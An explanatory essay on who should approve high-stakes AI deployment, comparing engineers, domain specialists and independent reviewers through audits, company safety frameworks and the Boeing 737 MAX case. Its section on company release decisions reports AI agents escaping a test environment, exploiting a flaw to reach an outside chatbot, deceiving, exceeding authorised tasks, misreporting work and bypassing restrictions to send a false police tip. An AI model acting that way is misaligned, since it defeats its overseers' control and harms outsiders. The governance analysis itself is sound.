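# Who should decide whether a high-stakes AI system is safe to deploy: engineers, domain specialists or independent risk reviewers

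## What a gatekeeper does and who the candidates are

A high-stakes AI system is one whose mistakes can kill people or deprive them of their liberty or livelihoods. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks to decide on loans, and governments to flag suspicious benefit claims. General-purpose models also count when people rely on them for such work. Before any of these systems is deployed, somebody has to judge that it is safe enough, and there is no agreement on who that should be.

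Three groups have a plausible claim to the role of gatekeeper. Engineers built the system. Domain specialists, such as doctors or credit officers, are trained in the field where people will use it. Independent reviewers study risk, ethics and regulation. They may work inside or outside the company, but they had no part in building the system.

Lawmakers now have to choose a gatekeeper. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. (An audit is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion.) The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, describes a range of proposals in its September 2026 article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Some would have private bodies certify models, some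 would have a government office approve systems before release, and others would place outside evaluators within AI companies. CDT warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public.

### Approval before use, supervision during it

The word "gatekeeper" comes from the law of corporate fraud. Gutter (2011), in *Whistleblowers Under the Dodd-Frank Act and Their Impact on Gatekeepers*, quotes the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who says gatekeepers can disrupt misconduct "by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". The usual example is an accountant whose signature a company needs before people will invest in it. In AI, a gatekeeper is a person or body whose approval a system needs, by rule or in practice, before deployment. Deployment means releasing the system to the public or putting it to real use inside an organisation. Both the developer, which builds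 the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or agency that uses it, may have a gatekeeper.

This definition is wider than the financial one, which covers only outsiders. An AI gatekeeper can work for the developer, and there need not be a wrongdoer to stop, since most unsafe systems result from honest mistakes. Because the definition says "in practice", a safety team with no formal veto counts as a gatekeeper if managers always heed its objections. A board that has a veto but hears about releases only afterwards hardly counts.

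Supervision, unlike gatekeeping, begins once the system is running. A doctor or a claims officer watches the output and can override it, an arrangement often called a "human in the loop". Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, argues that high stakes make this safeguard less dependable, because intervention in a crisis comes too late and draws on the same biases and gaps in information that the system was meant to correct. In his example, software sends police to calls by predicted risk and keeps sending them to minority neighbourhoods. Officers could second-guess each recommendation, but the fault lies in the training data and in the stand-ins for risk that the designers chose, and somebody could have examined both before launch. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports similar doubts among financial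 regulators, with executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, suggesting that overall accountability matters more.

Santoro's argument works best for faults that a careful person could have foreseen, but not all faults are foreseeable. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described a gap between how models perform in controlled safety tests and how they behave in the world. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and users find new uses for it. They want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and a new review after a major release or a serious incident, which means a system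 would need approval many times.

### The case for and against each candidate

The case for engineers is that they choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide which tests to run, so they can often fix a fault before anyone else could see it. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes professional licences because engineering decisions give rise to the harm, so a check on engineers acts at the source. But Sharma also writes that engineers today work at the direction of companies pursuing profit, and either do not know how to build better systems or have been told not to, which counts against giving them the decision.

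Brundage and colleagues describe how the pressure affects people inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Deadlines push safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Groupthink adds to this pressure, because members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and help each other explain away warnings. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing it recommends, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The mechanism is still believable, and it does not require anyone to act in bad faith.

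Domain specialists know what harm looks like in a hospital ward or a benefits office, so they are the people most likely to notice when an evaluation leaves out something important. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that developers often exclude specialists when deciding what to measure, and end up with misleading evaluations. He wanted specialists involved before development starts, while the team is still defining success. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research added that evaluators usually measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters most.

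A domain specialist may not understand the model, and so may not know which of its failures are accidents and which will recur. Expertise in a field also tends to belong to the people who run it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that companies selling police software attend to the needs of the police, while residents whose safety is at stake may want something else. A police officer is a domain specialist in policing, but residents may not want that officer to be the one who approves the software. Finally, a general-purpose model has no single domain, so it is unclear which specialists to ask.

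Independent reviewers can refuse to approve a system without ending a project of their own. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed. Reviewers who visit several companies can also use what they learn at one when they review the next. But they have less access to a system than a company's own staff. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

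Reviewers may also fall back on checklists, and Brundage and colleagues name the "checkbox exercise" as a danger for their own proposal. Raji and colleagues give an example from face recognition. The US standards institute, NIST, was competent and independent, with no stake in the products, but for years its regular tests of commercial software did not measure differences between demographic groups. The software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men, and this emerged only after researchers outside government had published their own audit. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

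### Ten thousand benefit claims

An invented case shows what each candidate would contribute. A government agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. A model flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

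The model classifies 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 claims correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. But only 90 of the 585 claims it flags, about 15%, are fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among honest claims produces far more flags than a high detection rate among fraudulent ones.

An engineer would distrust the 95%, because a program that flagged nobody would be correct on 9,900 claims and score 99%. The engineer would look instead at the catch rate of 90%, and at the fact that a flagged claim is about fifteen times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, which makes the program useful for sorting claims. The engineer also knows that the threshold can be changed. A stricter setting might catch only 70 frauds but flag just 99 honest claims. The share of flags that are correct would rise to 41%, but 20 more frauds would get through. An engineer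 can produce many such settings, but engineering gives no reason to prefer one.

A benefits officer would want to know what happens to a person after a flag. If the flag stops the payment, 495 honest households go without money and some will miss the rent, whereas a phone call would take ten minutes of their time. The officer might recognise many of them as seasonal workers whose income varies, and might remember that the model learned from old agency records that count careless form-filling as fraud. At two hours per investigation, staff would spend 1,170 hours on the flagged claims, or 13 hours for each fraud found. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton made the general point at the National Academies workshop that a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision.

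The risk reviewer would ask who the 495 falsely flagged claimants are. Suppose 2,000 of the honest claimants have irregular earnings and receive 300 of the false flags. The system then falsely flags 15% of them and about 2.5% of the other 7,900, though the overall rate is still 5%. The reviewer would also check whether the vendor ran the test, whether "95% accurate" is the only number that senior officials saw, and how a claimant appeals. Officers with 585 flags to clear may start to believe them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

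The reviewer probably would not think of seasonal workers without the officer, and could not get the breakdown by group without the engineer. Even with all this information, someone must still decide how many wrongly stopped payments to accept for each fraud caught. Santoro calls such trade-offs policy choices that need democratic accountability, and none of the three is specially qualified to make them.

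### Five questions for any gatekeeper

Since expertise alone does not settle the matter, it helps to ask the same things of every gatekeeper, in whatever industry:

1. What does the gatekeeper know?
2. What can the gatekeeper see?
3. Who pays the gatekeeper?
4. What can the gatekeeper stop?
5. What does the gatekeeper answer for?

These are similar to the features Raji and colleagues use to compare audit systems in fields from finance to health care: the scope of the audit, the auditor's independence, privileges such as access, professional standards, and what must happen after the findings.

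How much a reviewer needs to see depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model they could look, how many queries they could make, and how much computing capacity they had. More queries and capacity helped more than deeper access when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average. But access to the model's inner layers was decisive for detecting a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The models in both tasks were small and built for the experiment, so the result indicates a tendency that may not always hold for frontier systems. It does suggest that outsiders with limited access are at the greatest disadvantage when the developer might cheat.

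Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the standard example of how pay can compromise a gatekeeper. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* treats it as the model case against the theory that no auditor would risk a reputation built over years for one client's fee. In 2000, Gutter recounts, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting, $2 million more than for the audit. In February 2001 Andersen's auditors discussed their discomfort with the shell companies Enron was using to move debt off its books. A week later they met the company's audit committee and did not mention it. Andersen had the knowledge, the access and the power to withhold its signature, but not a good enough reason to use them. Gutter, drawing on Coffee's work, adds that US legislation and court rulings had reduced what gatekeepers stood to lose in court, and that a reputation for caution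 is worth little in a boom, when investors have stopped asking for it.

A gatekeeper can stop a deployment through a veto, a legally required signature, or a refusal that would embarrass the company. A reviewer with none of these is an adviser, and Raji and colleagues warn that companies may ignore what an audit finds. Being accountable for the decision is different from making it well. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examine a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given purpose. They recommend that the company, here Google DeepMind, be the author of any safety case behind a deployment decision, because it takes responsibility for the release. Checklists tend to omit whether a test measures the risk that the argument depends on, but the outside reviewers say this needs to be asked as well as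 whether the model passed.

### Three lines and three parties

Large organisations seldom rely on one gatekeeper. Most divide the work using the three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the managers and staff who provide the product and own its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) replaced the older text of the model in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the core structure unchanged.

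*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies. Research leads and product managers form the first line, and responsibility passes up through them to the executives in charge of research and technology. Engineers who approve their own systems are therefore first-line gatekeepers. Domain specialists could belong to the first or second line.

The model makes it difficult to have an independent gatekeeper. According to the IIA, internal audit keeps its independence by staying out of management decisions, including decisions about risk. Approving a release is such a decision, so the most independent employees cannot act as gatekeeper without giving up the independence that makes them useful. The job therefore falls to the first two lines, but the IIA accepts that the second line is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting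 arrangements. The board can overrule everyone, but it has to rely on what others report to it.

Schuett searched for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none, even though 75% of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries said their organisations followed it. Critics say that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Others worry that the model creates a false sense of security because, in a phrase Schuett quotes, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Frontier developers have been slow to try it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for a third line but conceded that senior management can capture it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025)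 found that assurance in these companies still covered little beyond narrow technical domains.

All three lines sit inside one organisation. Reviews can also be classified by the reviewer's relation to the product. In a first-party review, a company examines its own work. Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in an international dictionary of technical standards, defines second-party review as review by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A bank testing a model before buying it is one example. The companion entry, Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), requires the reviewer to be independent of both the provider and users' interests.

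Writers on AI policy define "second party" and "third party" differently. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a contractor working for the developer counts as a second party, and only a reviewer with no contract counts as a third party. Raji and colleagues follow the older convention and cite the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar as an example of a third party. The same firm, doing the same work for the same fee, can therefore be a second party in one document and a third party in another, so a company's claim to have had a "third-party audit" does not establish who paid for it.

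Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, grades independence from low to high according to who controls which systems are reviewed, what questions the reviewer may ask and what the public gets to read. Reviews at the low end have the best access and leave records that later reviewers can use. Bogen considers high independence necessary to bring out risks that a company would rather not discuss and to create pressure to deal with them. A developer's staff deciding whether to release their own model are at the low end of the scale.

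## Release decisions by AI companies' own staff

Frontier developers decide for themselves when a model is ready for release, and the largest have published safety frameworks that explain how. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that these frameworks typically contain a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development, and plans for internal and external oversight. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Under both, OpenAI makes the release decision.

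The steps in these frameworks apply only to catastrophic risks. OpenAI's policy counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The document for regulators sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A benefits model that wrongly stopped payments to 495 households would fall far below both thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic have other policies for smaller harms.

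### From capability tests to the board

Staff begin by testing what a model can do. OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended systems with no human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. Under the 2025 framework, staff must halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

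Staff cannot test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so they rely on tests that approximate the real task. A low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, and has sometimes counted a threshold as crossed because staff could not rule it out. The company calls its final finding a "holistic judgment", which can reflect wishful thinking as well as expertise.

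Next, staff test the safeguards. Some stop people from misusing the model, such as programs that screen requests for help with hacking. Others guard against misalignment, which is when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's procedure has three stages, according to a summary by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A new model first runs in an isolated research environment, then employees use it for real work, and finally it is released to the public. It must pass a safety review before each move. Before it leaves isolation, staff test whether it evades restrictions and replay old sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how it behaves. Once employees are using it, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and what employees notice helps OpenAI decide whether to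 release it publicly. Outside testers also examine the most capable models, but the company makes the decision.

OpenAI staff then write up the results in one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, internal experts draft a Risk Report that sets out the threats, the precautions and the reasons why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and at least 200 employees receive the final text without redactions. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release, but it writes a separate analysis for a model much more capable than its predecessors.

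At OpenAI, the two reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends the safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's advisory group.

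Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels" needs a safety case that an internal governance body finds adequate before general release. Google DeepMind also aims to inform government authorities if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with, but it does not commit to asking their permission.

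### Who can overrule whom

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic can overrule their safety staff. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because a rejected recommendation would usually stay inside the company.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of the board, normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They could object, and in the long run they could replace the people responsible, but the model might already be in use. However, when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company under pressure would find that argument the most convenient.

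The role of Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic awkwardly combines carrying out the policy, interpreting it, approving deployments and receiving complaints that the company has broken it. To compensate, Anthropic lets employees complain anonymously or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

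Outside experts join the process late. Anthropic must commission an external review only if a model could largely automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. In April 2026, Anthropic added that the trust can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment publicly. The executives have normally decided by then, although Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

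### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI provided the best evidence so far that such a process can stop a product. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could do more complex work with less help, into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company's researchers raised concerns during internal testing. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the task a user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond instructions without checking back. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026,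 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed" at the time of the decision, with GPT-6 Astra out early that month and two more models the week before. OpenAI had also accepted delays to its training that summer, pausing part of it for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. New monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, reports Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

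This shows that insiders can say no and that managers sometimes agree, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when safety and revenue conflict. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The summer's measures followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already embarrassed OpenAI. A harder test would be a model that is popular with customers but puts people who don't use it at risk.

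It is also unclear what standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions deception under "research categories", which are risks that staff are still learning to measure, and not as one of the three abilities that the company tracks. The safety team presumably had a standard in mind, but outsiders could not have applied it. They face the same difficulty with the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI publishes test results with its leading models, but the scores are hard to interpret without a pass mark.

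### What builders can see and fix

Another episode that September shows the case for builders more clearly. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training on a search task found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, 日本時事新聞 reports, and an employee began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. They then halted training and evaluation of the most capable models until 1 October, found the cause and added two independent barriers.

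An outside reviewer could have done little of this. The staff knew what the training environment was supposed to allow, could read the records without asking anyone, and had the authority to stop the work and the skill to repair the fault. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had far less access. Outside review can also be too slow. When a company releases several models in a month, a reviewer who needs six weeks to understand one will be reporting on a product the company has already replaced.

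Even with full access to a system, a company's staff may not check the right things. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it. The police, whose site had filed the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

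To its credit, Anthropic published the episode. But its staff had every advantage cited in the argument for letting builders decide, and they still did not notice the model's actions for two months. They were running the evaluations to learn about the model and were probably not watching for effects on strangers. A police officer would have recognised at once why a false murder tip matters, whatever its technical cause.

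The incident also weakens the case for relying on a single safety check at public release. Claude acted on real websites during evaluations and internal use, which exposed members of the public to it before, or apart from, any decision to release it to them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. If so, many safety decisions have to be made inside the company, when few outsiders know that the model exists. It is therefore important that staff make these decisions well, but also worrying if nobody else is involved.

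### Competition and the missing outside check

Staff who decide on releases know that rivals are making similar decisions, and company frameworks take this into account. Fortune (2025) reports that, under 2025 changes to its policy, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Experts were divided on the changes, and some praised OpenAI for publishing its rules at all.

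Anthropic has moved in the same direction. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

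The argument is reasonable for one company considered alone, but if every developer makes it by pointing to the others, nobody pauses. It also requires staff to judge how dangerous their rivals' models are, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. An outside body with authority over all the developers would not face this dilemma, because it could hold them all to the same rule.

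A company can also change its rules while it is applying them. On 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced that its coming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the rating, the first of its kind, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was on sale within the month. The old framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI deserves some credit for giving its own product the highest risk rating. But its staff set the threshold, measured the model and judged the safeguards, while the company was revising the rules for all three. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026. Some of the changes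 added oversight, and revising the rules is sensible when the technology changes this fast. But a company that can revise its rules so easily is less bound by them than a manufacturer is by a law.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before employees may use a new model for anything except safety tests. The wait would begin when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and would last 10 days at first and eventually perhaps 90. A manager with a deadline could not shorten it, though the auditor could permit early use in an emergency. The builders would keep their access and do the testing themselves, so the rule would not prevent them from interpreting the results too favorably.

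Anthropic says in its own policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in current regulation that include independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. Some evaluators have begun to work on developers' premises, as OpenAI describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but OpenAI's managers still decide what to release.

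### Whether worried employees should leave

If company staff are the main gatekeepers, it matters who they are, and in the autumn of 2026 some of the most worried were leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026).

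Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, from which outsiders learn what the company's tests found. OpenAI could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved only days before. Both accounts can be true, since a company can stop one bad release and still have a culture in which people find it hard to object. Outsiders have no good way to find out how often staff object or what happens when they do.

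On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to quit, in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The way these companies make decisions offers some support for that advice, because executives can reject a safety researcher's objections. Meanwhile, the researcher's presence makes the company look more trustworthy, and the work may help it build the next model sooner. Someone who has left has no stake in the next release and can explain the dangers to lawmakers and the public.

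The argument for staying is that somebody will run the tests regardless, and if the most cautious people quit, staff who are on average less cautious will decide what counts as a failure. GPT-6.1 Astra might well be on sale if the researchers who raised concerns had resigned in August. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He is the chief executive of Anthropic and needs such people to stay, so he is not neutral, but the point about choices is hard to dispute. People who see a serious risk from AI evidently can work inside a frontier developer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, the same newsletter reports,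 although he considers current models low-risk.

Whether an employee should stay or leave probably depends on the job. A researcher whose tests can delay a release gives up more influence by leaving than one whose reports nobody reads. Employees who stay can also speak up, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts that would prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed in late July 2026. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development deliberately. Many people who build these models and have chosen to stay evidently do not want their employers alone to decide how fast development goes.

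## Boeing engineers who certified aircraft for the regulator

Unlike AI companies, aircraft makers cannot release a product on their own authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American aircraft before anyone may sell or fly it. But the FAA delegates most of the checking to the manufacturers' employees, who judge their company's designs on the government's behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement.

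### Why the FAA delegates

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets federal standards. Each plane built then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can let a manufacturer's staff do much of the work for the type certificate and issue airworthiness certificates themselves.

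The fullest account of how Boeing engineers certified aircraft for the FAA is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It explains that the FAA delegates certification work because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Boeing had about 1,500 employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers. To do the work itself, the FAA would have had to hire many hundreds of specialists, most of whom it could only have found in the industry.

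Between the 1920s and the 1940s, officials began letting designated individuals inside or outside the manufacturers decide whether a product complied with the rules, according to a history in slides from the FAA (2023). The FAA appointed each engineer individually, and the engineer dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. An engineer who worked under both this system and the one that replaced it told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

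In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates certification work to a unit within a company. An experienced company such as Boeing could appoint the unit's members with little FAA involvement. Boeing's engineers also communicated with FAA specialists through company managers and advisers, partly to limit the number of questions the specialists received. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that this prevented engineers from sharing concerns freely. The FAA could still remove members but rarely did, and one case under the older system had taken more than three years. Engineers in the unit depended on Boeing for their appointment, salary and any promotion.

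### What Boeing knew about MCAS

In 2011 Boeing decided to update the 737 because it did not think it had time to design a new aircraft to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. As a result, when the nose was already high, engine thrust could push it higher still, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

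Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

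Boeing had evidence of the danger by November 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's documents gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds. The company restated the test pilot's result in six updates of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and several delegated engineers knew about it. None of them told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

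In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe the MCAS software. According to an email summarising the meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. The group agreed to keep the name MCAS internally but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, a system the 737 already had. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing has since said that it told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and described it as new. The committee's staff agree that Boeing disclosed the system's existence, but they argue that its description drew attention away from what was new.

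In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who certified aircraft for the regulator asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was vulnerable, but Boeing did not change the design. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved only once per activation and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

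Test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speeds, and on 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at those speeds. The redesigned MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, up from the original limit of 0.6. The chief project engineer approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

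That June, a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, and a delegated engineer questioned whether pilots could counteract them. Boeing reviewed the matter, found no "real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. One employee wrote that it was not a safety issue, except that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the plane badly out of trim. Another employee, asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The warning and the reply both stayed within Boeing.

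### What reached the FAA

Delegation was supposed to free the FAA to concentrate on new and risky features. In 2013 the FAA gave Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016. When it rejected the other because of errors in January 2017, it also authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX that March.

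Boeing says it told the FAA about the redesign many times and that FAA staff saw the expanded system in flight tests. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some supporting documents. Different FAA offices received different pieces of information. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers, which examine particular features of an aircraft, was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that such a paper would probably have revealed how MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. The panel made this judgement in hindsight, but FAA engineers were competent to answer that question.

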